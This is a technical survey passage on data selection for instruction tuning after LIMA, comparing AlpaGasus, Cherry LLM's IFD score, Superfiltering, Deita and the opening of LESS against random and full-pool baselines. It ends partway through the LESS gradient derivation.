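# Choosing fewer, better instruction-tuning examples after LIMA: AlpaGasus, Cherry LLM, Deita and LESS

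## May 2023: LIMA and the question of which examples to train on

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from an enormous amount of raw text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since many web pages go on that way. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on examples that pair an instruction with a response, so that it answers requests. Data selection is the problem of deciding which examples to use from a larger collection, called the pool.

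Many projects had trained on as many examples as possible, and some instruction datasets ran to millions. In May 2023 Zhou, Liu and colleagues reported in *LIMA* that 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to make a competent assistant. Within nine months other groups had published four ways of choosing such examples automatically: AlpaGasus and Cherry LLM that summer, then Deita and LESS over the winter. It proved harder to establish whether these methods work better than random selection.

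Two of the four, Cherry LLM and LESS, rely on a quantity called the loss. During training the model reads the instruction and then, token by token, assigns a probability to whatever the response actually contains next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, the Cherry LLM paper, write it for an answer A of N tokens to a question Q as

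$$L(A \mid Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid Q, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69; at one tenth, it is about 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the examples, whether their answers are right or wrong.

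The other recurring tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. Li and colleagues compute one by running an instruction through the model and averaging its last layer's outputs across the words. A program can use embeddings to skip near-duplicates, or to group the pool into clusters and draw examples from each.

### What LIMA trained on, and what it found

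The LIMA group, mostly at Meta AI, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's pretrained model LLaMA for 15 passes over exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They did not use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the further stage in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers.

Zhou and colleagues describe the data as 750 examples from community forums and 250 written by hand. The forum examples are 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. The authors wrote only 200 of the other 250 themselves and took the remaining 50, with light edits, from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. Much of the strict filtering concerned style. From Stack Exchange they took only top answers with a score of at least 10, and excluded any that were shorter than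 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096 or written in the first person. They wanted varied prompts, with responses that all read as if one helpful assistant had written them.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of five other models on 300 test prompts, and the authors repeated the comparison using GPT-4 as the annotator. The figures are percentages of prompts.

| LIMA against | Human annotators: win / tie / loss | GPT-4 as annotator: win / tie / loss |
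|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 64 / 19 / 17 |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, with RLHF) | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| Bard (Google) | 33 / 25 / 42 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24 / 22 / 54 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18 / 25 / 57 | 19 / 15 / 66 |

The commercial assistants of April 2023 were still ahead, GPT-4 by a wide margin. The Alpaca row matters most for data selection. Alpaca 65B is the same pretrained model trained on 52 times as many examples, and it lost two comparisons with LIMA for every one it won. But the row can't show which differences between the training sets mattered, because they differ in more than size. People wrote most of LIMA's responses, while a language model wrote Alpaca's. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) notes that LIMA's examples are also much longer.

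The paper's ablations, experiments that vary one ingredient at a time, come closer to an answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller 7-billion-parameter LLaMa on 2,000 examples per run, because training on 1,000 was less stable at this size, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6. The average grade was 3.83 for filtered Stack Exchange data and 3.33 for an unfiltered sample of the same size from the same site. This difference is the cleanest evidence in the paper that choosing examples helps. Training on wikiHow, where the articles are good but every prompt is a "how to" question, gave 3.49. They attribute the lower grade to the uniform prompts, though they grant that the two websites differ in other ways too. When they increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000, the grade stayed roughly flat.

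All the extra examples behind that plateau came from one source, and the only measure was a chatbot's rating of helpfulness, so more data of other kinds might still help, and performance on mathematics might keep improving. When LIMA's training data contained no conversations, the model gave excellent replies in 45.2% of the turns in ten test dialogues. After the authors added 30 dialogues and retrained it, the share rose to 76.1%. The test is tiny, but a few examples of a missing kind seem to have helped a lot.

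### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A pretrained model can already produce a good answer, along with every other sort of text on the internet, and tuning gets it to write like a helpful assistant. If that is right, the model has little to learn from tuning, and they infer that a rather small set of examples could be enough.

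The hypothesis is loosely worded, and people have argued past each other about it since. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, observe that it doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters point to models that adapt after a few examples, and critics point to tasks on which performance keeps improving with much more training. The paper proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Its results partly support both sides. Programs of as little as 151 kilobytes, training data included, got strong performance out of pretrained models on some tasks, but reaching the point where a pretrained model's scores level off typically took megabytes to gigabytes.

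The hypothesis is a reason to expect that some small set of examples will be enough, but a much weaker reason to expect that finding one takes a clever method. If a model learns only a format from tuning, perhaps it could learn that format from almost any thousand sound and consistent examples.

### Alpaca, and the problem of selecting from a pool

Zhou and colleagues concede that writing and choosing examples by hand takes great effort and is hard to scale. But machine-written examples were already cheap. In March 2023 Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca* (2023), had started from 175 human-written pairs and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (the DaVinci003 of the table) to write similar ones. The resulting dataset of 52,002 examples cost less than $500. In their own blind comparison, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on it performed about as well as text-davinci-003, with 90 wins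 to 89.

Nobody had checked Alpaca's 52,002 examples one by one. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which describes a repaired version, many instructions referred to material on the internet, and the model that wrote the responses made something up. The card also lists an instruction to calculate the area of a rectangle of 4 cm by 5 cm, for which the response is blank. Other items call for a logo or have wrong answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, argue that such items do harm as well as waste computation, which fits how the loss works. Removing the worst examples might therefore improve the model with less training.

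Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, the Deita paper, put the task formally. Let X = {x₁, …, xₙ} be the pool, each xᵢ an instruction with its response. A selection strategy π picks from X a subset S of size m, and m is the budget. Let Q be the performance of the model after training on that subset. The best strategy is then

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; Q\left(S_\pi^{(m)}\right)$$

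Nobody can solve this directly, because the number of ways to choose 1,000 examples from Alpaca's 52,002 has more than 2,000 digits, and finding Q for even one of them means training a model and testing it. Every practical method therefore replaces Q with a proxy that is easier to compute, usually a score for each example, in the hope that high-scoring examples make a good training set.

### How the papers measure success

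The choice of Q also matters, and LIMA's results are a reason for caution about the obvious candidate, loss on held-out examples. As LIMA's training went on, perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's responses rose too. The LIMA team ended up choosing by hand which checkpoint to keep. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) still states the problem in terms of held-out loss before turning to other tests.

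Most of the papers instead use an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Judges can also favor longer answers. When they padded 23 answers with rephrased copies of the lists they contained, GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time and GPT-4 only 8.7%. Newer judges still have this length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it varies by model family, so a correction tuned to one provider's judge may fail on another's.

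Order is the easier bias to handle. In both AlpaGasus and Cherry LLM the judge sees each pair of responses twice, once in each order. A model wins if it comes out ahead both times, or once with a tie; one victory each, or two ties, is a tie; anything else is a loss. The papers then condense the results into a winning score:

$$\text{winning score} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{all comparisons}} + 1$$

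A winning score of 1 means parity, and the range runs from 0 to 2. LIMA predates this convention, but its results against Alpaca 65B can illustrate it. Human annotators gave LIMA 53 wins, 21 ties and 26 losses per hundred prompts, for a score of (53 − 26)/100 + 1 = 1.27. GPT-4's verdicts on the same models and prompts give (64 − 17)/100 + 1 = 1.47, so a winning score means little unless the judge is named. A score of 1.27 also doesn't mean "27% better", since 27 wins and 73 ties would produce the same score.

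Chat benchmarks use an LLM judge to grade open-ended answers. MT-Bench, built by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, and AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks have answers that a program can check. They include MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and TydiQA (questions in a range of languages). The two kinds can give different results. Zheng and colleagues remark that MMLU scores barely differ between a tuned chatbot and its pretrained base model, although users strongly prefer the chatbot. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) found that preference judgments, human or machine, miss differences in ability that checkable benchmarks reveal.

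"Alignment" in this literature mostly means scores on such tests. Liu and colleagues call their Q "alignment performance" and measure it with MT-Bench. The word has a different meaning in AI safety, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid the confusion. LIMA did include a small safety check, in which the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

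### Beating the full pool and beating chance

A paper on data selection can claim that a model trained on the chosen subset beats one trained on the whole pool. A different claim is that it beats the random baseline, which is the same model trained on an equal number of examples drawn at random from that pool.

Suppose a method picks 5,000 examples from 50,000 and the result scores 1.15 against the full-pool model. The method may have found the good examples, or the pool may be so repetitive that any 5,000 would do. The full-pool model may also have trained for too long, since the same number of passes over ten times the data means ten times as many updates. A model trained on a random 5,000 for the same time differs only in the choice of examples. If it also scores 1.15, using fewer examples still saves computation, but the method chose no better than chance. One random draw can be lucky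 or unlucky, so a careful comparison needs several.

A selection method can also choose better examples than chance would and still do worse than training on the full dataset. Han and Huang selected 30% of a medical dataset, trained Llama-3.1-8B on it, and tested the model on the medical part of MMLU. It got 65.33% right, compared with 45.67% when trained on a random 30% and 71.33% when trained on the full dataset.

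Their main experiments have no random baseline. The same Llama model, trained on a tenth of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, reached a winning score of 1.215 against the model trained on the full pool. Four rival methods with quite different selection criteria also beat the full pool, with scores from 1.076 to 1.198, which is roughly what one would expect if much of the gain came from using less data.

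## Summer 2023: AlpaGasus and Cherry LLM score each example on its own

AlpaGasus came out in July 2023 and Cherry LLM in August. Each scores every example in the pool and keeps the highest scorers, regardless of which others it has selected. AlpaGasus uses a grade from ChatGPT as the score, while Cherry LLM calculates the score from the losses of the same model it later trains. Both papers compare their selections with random examples and with the full pool.

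### AlpaGasus: ChatGPT grades the pool

Chen and colleagues sent each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples to ChatGPT and asked it to rate the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5, then explain the rating. They kept the 9,229 examples rated 4.5 or higher, about 18% of the pool.

ChatGPT gave low ratings to broken examples, such as a 2.0 for a blank response to a request for a logo. But most of the examples the threshold removes aren't broken. AlpaGasus also tested a lower threshold of 4.0, which kept about 39,000 examples. Ratings move in half-point steps, so some 30,000 of the 43,000 examples rejected by the original threshold must have scored exactly 4.0. One of these is a sound paragraph comparing commercial and investment banks, which ChatGPT marked down for lack of detail. The model trained on the 39,000 examples beat the model trained on all of Alpaca on two test sets and had no advantage on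 two others, so removing the lowest-rated quarter of Alpaca helped only modestly.

The stricter threshold did better. AlpaGasus trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B) and had GPT-4 compare their responses to 730 prompts from four test sets. At both sizes, the model trained on the selected examples beat the full-pool model on all four sets. It also beat a model trained on 9,229 random examples. Three people then compared the 13B model trained on the selected examples with the 13B full-pool model on 160 prompts. By majority verdict, the model trained on the selected examples won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33, for a winning score of 1.19. The human study did not include a model trained on random examples.

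On benchmarks with checkable answers the differences are smaller. DROP tests reasoning about a passage of text, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Benchmark | 7B: full 52k / random 9k / selected 9k | 13B: full 52k / random 9k / selected 9k |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 33.01 / 31.89 / 33.76 | 38.67 / 38.60 / 38.92 |
| DROP | 25.87 / 25.88 / 26.03 | 33.84 / 33.40 / 34.40 |
| HumanEval | 11.69 / 11.59 / 12.20 | 15.74 / 15.24 / 15.86 |
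| MMLU | 40.86 / 36.93 / 38.78 | 47.89 / 44.98 / 46.12 |

Models trained on the selected examples beat those trained on random ones in all eight comparisons, but some of the margins are tiny. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the 7B model's lead is a single problem. On MMLU, models trained on the full pool score about two points higher than those trained on the selected examples, at both sizes. Cutting the data at random lowers the MMLU score by three to four points, and choosing examples with ChatGPT recovers a little under half of that loss.

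Training on the selected data also seemed to make the model weaker at coding. GPT-4 rated the 7B model at least as good as the full-pool model in 22 of 29 skills, but code generation was among the exceptions. To find out why, Chen and colleagues searched Alpaca for the names of four programming languages. The filter had kept only 85 of the 718 examples that mentioned one, removing 88% of the coding examples compared with 82% of the whole pool.

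That explanation is weaker than it seems, because a filter with no bias against code would still have kept only about 127 of the 718 coding examples. AlpaGasus didn't test whether putting some back would restore the skill, and HumanEval, which tests coding directly, shows no loss. The paper's advice to keep a balance between kinds of task is still sensible, but scoring each example on its own can't ensure that balance.

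Chen and colleagues also trained on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 of their 9,229 selected examples, and the model trained on all 9,229 did best on every test set. About 6,000 were enough to match the full, unfiltered pool. The gains from more data may not contradict LIMA's plateau, because every run made the same number of passes over its data and the smaller runs may have stopped too early. The paper's settings for a 7B model were 128 examples per update and three passes, compared with LIMA's 15, so 3,000 examples give about 70 updates and 9,229 give about 216.

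### The 1,000 longest responses

In February 2024 Zhao and colleagues tried a much simpler rule, which was to choose the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these and, separately, on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had rated highest. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 both preferred the model trained on the longest responses. ChatGPT had given most of those responses a score of only 3.5, too low for AlpaGasus to include them.

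Accuracy ratings could plausibly miss them because a short answer has fewer places to go wrong. The Alpaca examples that Chen and colleagues print with a perfect 5.0 are all one-liners, such as "Good luck" for the French "Bonne chance". If the top of the ratings is full of such examples, taking only the top 1,000 is a bit unfair to AlpaGasus, whose selection also includes longer answers rated 4.5. But Zhao and colleagues also compared all of AlpaGasus's 9,000-odd examples with the 9,000 longest responses, using the same training settings, and the longest won on all five test sets.

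Choosing the longest examples also worked better than choosing at random. With PaLM-2 as the judge, the model trained on the longest 1,000 examples won 72.1% of comparisons against one trained on a random 1,000, and lost 9.9%. The advantage was much smaller on the WizardLM dataset, 70,000 examples for which ChatGPT had rewritten simple instructions into harder ones. There, the model trained on the longest examples won 39.7% of comparisons and lost 31.2%.

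Training on long responses might raise a model's scores only by teaching it to write long answers, if LLM judges favor length. In one of several tests of this, Zhao and colleagues prevented the rival Llama models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made all the models' answers similar in length. Both judges still preferred the model trained on the longest responses. But a model forced to continue after it has finished will probably add padding, so this test was fairly easy for the preferred model to pass.

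A fairer test used Mistral-7B, another base model. The researchers asked the top-rated model for several paragraphs and the longest-response model for as few words as possible, adjusting the prompts until the answers averaged 143 and 158 tokens, respectively. Both judges still preferred the longest-response model. The researchers also raised the limit on answer length for their best Llama-2-7B model, which made its answers over a third longer but barely changed its AlpacaEval 2.0 score.

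People who were told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the 1,000 longest responses to the model trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 comparisons. They did not compare the longest-response model with the one trained on the examples ChatGPT rated highest. The runs on 1,000 examples used 15 epochs and a limit of 2,048 tokens per example, while the run on all of Alpaca used three epochs and a limit of 512.

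The longest responses and the top-rated ones perform more similarly on standard chat benchmarks than the head-to-head results suggest. The paper has seven comparisons between them on AlpacaEval 2.0 or MT-Bench, across three base models and two pools. The longest responses lead in four and the top-rated ones in three. With Mistral-7B, the longest responses win on AlpacaEval 2.0 (7.13 to 4.91) but lose on MT-Bench (5.80 to 6.06). These results are too mixed to say that length is the better criterion. But sorting by length is free, so a method that pays for 52,000 ChatGPT ratings should clearly beat it.

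### Cherry LLM: how much does the instruction help?

In Cherry LLM, Li and colleagues tried to find the examples a model could learn most from, using only that model's own losses and no outside grader.

They begin by giving the model a little practice, since a pretrained model may not yet treat an instruction as an instruction. They sort the pool's instructions into 100 clusters by embedding, take ten examples from each, and train the model on these 1,000 for a single pass. With the resulting model they compute two losses for every example in the pool. One is the loss on the response A given its instruction Q, and the other is the loss on the same response with no instruction in front of it. The instruction-following difficulty, or IFD score, is the ratio:

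$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

Suppose a response has a loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.2 when the instruction precedes it, giving an IFD score of 0.6. A second response, with losses of 0.6 and 0.3, scores 0.5. The instruction removes 40% of the loss in the first case and 50% in the second, so the first example counts as harder and Cherry LLM would pick it first.

Dividing by L(A) is meant to cancel out the difficulty of the text itself. A poem, for example, has a high loss whatever the instruction, because poems are hard to predict. A score above 1 means that the instruction made the response harder to predict, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the two don't match. They discard those examples and select the ones with the highest scores below 1. This may let in some poor examples, because a score of 0.98 means only that the instruction barely helps the model predict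 the response. The task may be demanding, or the response may barely answer it.

On Alpaca, the top 5% of examples by IFD are largely requests to write stories, explain concepts and generate lists, while the bottom 5% are full of requests to rewrite or edit a sentence. This makes sense because an instruction that includes the sentence to edit already contains most of the answer. In a long story, the earlier paragraphs help the model predict the later ones, so the instruction adds little. High IFD therefore probably goes with long responses, and some of Cherry LLM's success may be the longest-response effect. The paper's ablations don't include selection by length, so they can't show whether this is the case.

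### What the Cherry LLM experiments found

With GPT-4 as judge, LLaMA-7B trained on the selected 5% of Alpaca beat the official Alpaca model, and a model trained on 10% of WizardLM beat one trained on all of it. Human evaluators also preferred the 5% Alpaca model, which had 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses on 100 prompts. They saw little difference between the WizardLM models, with 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses for the 10% model.

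| Test | Alpaca: full / random 5% / selected 5% | WizardLM: full / selected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 42.65 / 53.52 / 53.92 | 53.07 / 52.90 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 76.91 / 79.33 / 79.49 | 77.44 / 78.95 |
| MMLU | 41.73 / 32.90 / 36.51 | 37.75 / 33.08 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.55 / 36.67 / 38.33 | 42.90 / 41.41 |
| AlpacaEval | 26.46 / not reported / 34.74 | 61.99 / 61.44 |

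Li and colleagues point out that their Alpaca model has a higher average than the official one on the first four tests, but nearly all of the gain comes from an 11-point jump on ARC, and the random 5% produces almost the same jump. IFD's main gain over random selection is 3.6 points on MMLU, where the selected data still trails the full pool by 5.2 points. For WizardLM, the gap is 4.7 points. But when they repeated the Alpaca experiment with Llama-2-13B, the selected 5% beat the full pool on MMLU, 55.65 to 54.05.

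The best evidence for the score comes from human comparisons with other ways of choosing 5% of Alpaca. On 100 prompts, people preferred the IFD selection to a random one by 58 to 19, with the rest ties. It won by 61 to 18 against examples spread evenly over clusters. It also won by 76 to 9 against the examples with the highest loss given the instruction, so dividing by L(A) improves the selection. Against the examples with the lowest IFD scores, which are mostly sentence-editing tasks, it won by 87 to 5. The low-IFD model still scored 34.83 on MMLU, slightly better than the random one.

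The practice round matters less. Practicing on about 300 examples helped as much as practicing on more. Even without the round, training on the top 10% of examples by IFD beat training on the full pool. Cherry LLM left the round out of its Llama-2 experiments.

### Superfiltering, and a second formula under the same name

Computing two losses for every example with a 7B model takes time. In February 2024 much of the same team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, gave the job to GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and skipped the practice round. They also defined the IFD score differently, as a ratio of perplexities. Since perplexity is the exponential of the loss, this amounts to

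$$\frac{\text{PPL}(A \mid Q)}{\text{PPL}(A)} = e^{\,L(A \mid Q) - L(A)}$$

The new formula depends on the difference between the two losses instead of their ratio. Both formulas give 1 when the instruction makes no difference, so for a given model they discard the same examples as mismatched. But they can rank the remaining examples in opposite orders. The response with losses of 2.0 and 1.2 now scores 0.45, and the one with 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.74, so the second counts as harder.

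The Cherry LLM paper lists both losses for five Alpaca examples, two of which it presents as worth selecting and three as not, so readers can compare the formulas on real data.

| Response | Loss alone | Loss given instruction | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the coronavirus (worth selecting) | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Poem about an unseen force (worth selecting) | 3.970 | 3.337 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
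| Report on a talk about car maintenance | 1.667 | 0.599 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| "Frustration", the emotion in a tweet | 6.593 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| First sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.497 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The ratios of losses match the scores in the paper except for the poem, for which the paper gives 0.928. The ratio of losses ranks the Austen quotation last, as intended, because the instruction removes nearly all of its loss. The ratio of perplexities ranks it above the poem, because the model predicts the quotation so well without the instruction that there is little loss to remove. A response with a loss of 0.1 without the instruction can't have a perplexity ratio below 0.90, however much the instruction helps, so the perplexity version favors text the model already predicts well.

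OpenDCAI's *SuperfilteringSampleEvaluator* (2025), a ready-made tool for scoring instruction data, uses the perplexity version with GPT-2. Readers therefore need to know which formula and model produced an IFD result before comparing it with another.

GPT-2 is a usable but rough substitute for a larger model when scoring examples. On Alpaca, its IFD ranking has a correlation of 0.68 with Llama-2-7B's, where 1 would mean identical order. But only 28% of the examples in GPT-2's top 5% are also in Llama-2-7B's top 5%. GPT-2 scored the pool in 8 minutes, compared with 161 for Llama-2-7B.

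Li and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on 5% of Alpaca chosen in various ways and had GPT-4 compare each result with the full-pool model on the 218 prompts of the WizardLM test set. GPT-2's selection got a winning score of 1.133, and the selection that Llama-2-7B made for itself got 1.303, so scoring with GPT-2 was faster but produced a worse selection. A random 5% got 0.936. That model, trained on 2,600 examples instead of 52,000, had only 14 more losses than wins, so a method that picks 5% of Alpaca has to improve only slightly on random selection to match the full pool.

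They also compared GPT-2's selections directly with selections based on ChatGPT's ratings, as in AlpaGasus. Models trained on GPT-2's selections scored 1.028 with 5% of the pool, practically a tie, and about 1.17 with 10% or 15%. Their advantage over the full-pool model nearly vanished with Alpaca-GPT4, whose responses were better to begin with. On 100 prompts, human evaluators preferred the model trained on GPT-2's 5% 49 times and the full-pool model 46 times.

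## December 2023 to February 2024: Deita adds variety and LESS selects for a target task

Scoring each example on its own can fill the selection with near-duplicates, because ten rewordings of the same good example all get high scores. Deita, which came out in December 2023, skips near-duplicates as it selects. LESS followed in February 2024 and selects for a single task. The user supplies a few examples of that task, and LESS looks for the training data most likely to improve the model at it.

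### How Deita learns to score complexity and quality

Liu and colleagues wanted examples with demanding instructions and good responses. ChatGPT could rate both, but rating hundreds of thousands of examples is expensive, and its ratings tend to bunch together. So the researchers collected a small set of more careful ratings from ChatGPT and trained two models to imitate them.

Deita started with 2,000 random examples from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrote each instruction five times, making it harder each time, such as by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. It then scored all six versions in one prompt from 1 to 5, with a 6 for anything too complex for it to answer. Deita trained a 7B LLaMA model to predict these scores from the instruction. It trained a second one in the same way to score quality, using responses that ChatGPT had repeatedly rewritten to be more helpful, detailed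 or creative.

One of the instructions asks for a birthday wish for someone who loves animals. On a scale from 1 to 10, ChatGPT gave four versions of it 8, 8, 7 and 8 when rating them separately, but 1, 2, 4 and 6 when rating them together. Most sensible requests look fairly complex when there is nothing to compare them with. Rating the versions together only requires identifying which one has an extra condition, and the rewriting usually adds one.

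Joint ranking spreads the scores out but doesn't make them right. Another instruction in the paper asks for three new lines of a poem, yet a three-line response got a 2 for quality, while the top score, a 5, went to a response with nine lines. The quality model may have learned in part to reward length. Deita also favors long conversations, because it adds up the complexity scores of all the turns.

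### Sorting, then skipping near-duplicates

Deita multiplies each example's complexity score by its quality score and sorts the pool by the product. It then goes down the list, adding each example unless it is too similar to one already selected, until it has the desired number of examples. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings from the 13B LLaMA model.

Suppose the pool has three examples and the budget is two.

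| Example | Complexity | Quality | Product | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 25 | |
| B | 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.95 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.40 |

Deita adds A first because the selection is still empty. B comes next, but its similarity to A is above the threshold of 0.9, so Deita skips it and takes C. Sorting by score alone would have picked A and B.

The rule has to work this way to add variety, but Liu and colleagues describe it differently. They call the 0.9 a cosine distance, and their algorithm adds an example when its distance from the nearest selected one is *below* 0.9. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so B is 0.05 away from A and C is 0.60 away. Both pass, and B takes the second place. Read literally, the rule lets near-duplicates in and rejects only examples that resemble nothing selected so far, so the threshold makes sense only as a similarity. The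 project's documentation, Deita (2023), lists a threshold of 0.9 and the metric "cosine", which fits either reading.

Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, a third-party implementation of the method, reverses the inequality and by default keeps only examples at a distance of 0.9 or more. All three examples above would fail that test. Argilla's tutorial sets the threshold to 0.04 instead. The code also measures the distance to the nearest neighbor in the whole pool, whereas Liu and colleagues compare each example only with those already selected. The code therefore drops both of two near-duplicates, including the better one. A result for "Deita" obtained with this tool may be weak evidence about the original algorithm.

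Liu and colleagues tested the filter separately, on examples with similar complexity and quality scores. Using it to choose 6,000 examples raised the MT-Bench score from 5.82 to 6.17 on one pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 on another.

### Deita against simpler ways of choosing

The stronger of the two pools combines about 300,000 examples from WizardLM and two collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and UltraChat. The weaker one has 100,000 examples, about half of them from Alpaca. The rest include 23,000 from FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks whose answers are often very short. For each criterion, Liu and colleagues selected the 6,000 highest-scoring examples, trained the 13B LLaMA on them, and evaluated the resulting model with MT-Bench. Because ChatGPT's ratings are expensive, they tested the AlpaGasus criterion on a random 50,000 examples from each pool, and they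 retested their own criterion on the same number of examples.

| Criterion | Examples searched | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | all | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Perplexity of the response | all | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| IFD score | all | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Length of the response | all | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Deita's complexity score | all | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Deita's quality score | all | 6.19 | 5.67 |
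| ChatGPT's accuracy rating (AlpaGasus) | 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Deita's complexity score | 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Deita's quality score | 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |

IFD did about as well as random selection on the stronger pool and very poorly on the weaker one, even though Cherry LLM had used it successfully on Alpaca. Liu and colleagues found that high-perplexity examples mostly had very short responses. IFD may also have selected mostly short responses once the pool included FLAN.

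On the weaker pool, choosing the longest responses gave an MT-Bench score of 5.65, nearly matching the 5.67 from choosing by Deita's quality score. On the stronger pool, Deita's quality score did better by a quarter of a point. The paper reports only one result for each setting, and MT-Bench has just 80 questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

When 6,000 examples were selected from 50,000 in the stronger pool, Deita's quality score matched random selection and its complexity score did slightly worse. Both did clearly better when the selection was from all 300,000 examples, which made 6,000 the top 2% instead of the top 12%. On the weaker pool, both beat random selection even with only 50,000 examples to choose from. These scores therefore seem to need a large number of candidates to be helpful when the pool is already good.

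This matters for the final comparison, which uses the stronger pool and combines both scores with the filter.

| Training data for LLaMA 13B | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deita | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.08 |
| Random | 6,000 | 5.84 | 73.91 |
| AlpaGasus | 6,000 | 5.61 | 71.21 |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 4.29 | 41.98 |

Deita beat random selection in a fair comparison, since both drew on the same pool. But AlpaGasus chose from a pool a sixth the size, and the paper reports no score for the complete Deita method with a pool that small. LIMA's training set is a sixth the size of Deita's and consists almost entirely of single exchanges, while every MT-Bench question has a follow-up.

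The gap between Deita and random selection was larger with a newer model. Mistral-7B scored 7.22 on MT-Bench after training on Deita's 6,000 examples and 5.89 after training on 10,000 random ones. Human evaluators saw a smaller difference. On 100 prompts, four fellow researchers preferred the LLaMA model trained on Deita's selection 34 times and the one trained on random examples 23 times, with 43 ties, for a winning score of 1.11.

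Deita's gains are uneven on benchmarks with checkable answers. With 10,000 examples each, Deita's LLaMA 13B averaged 64.27 across ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, compared with 60.14 for random selection. Most of that difference comes from a 13-point lead on MMLU. With Llama-2-13B, the two methods scored almost the same on MMLU, 55.33 to 55.22, so the 13-point lead is hard to credit to the selection method.

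Liu and colleagues also varied the number of examples Deita selected. Training on 3,000 of them gave about the same MT-Bench score as training on the entire stronger pool. As Deita selected more examples, performance improved at first and then declined. They conclude that even a good pool contains a limited number of really useful examples.

### LESS: estimating how training on one example affects another

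Deita gives an example the same score whatever the model will be used for, but a model that answers questions about Bengali texts probably needs different training data from one that solves logic puzzles. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the problem of selecting data for a particular task "targeted instruction tuning". They try to predict how much training on each example in the pool would lower the loss on the target task.

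Training changes the model's weights, θ, in small steps. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ, is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The simplest way to train is to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a training example z and a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, this gives

$$\theta^{t+1} - \theta^t = -\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^t)$$

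Now take a different example z′, from the target task. If the step is small, the change in its loss is roughly the change in each weight times the slope of the target loss for that weight, added up over all the weights:

$$\ell(z';\theta^{t+1}) - \ell(z';\theta^t) \approx -\eta\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta^t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta^t)$$

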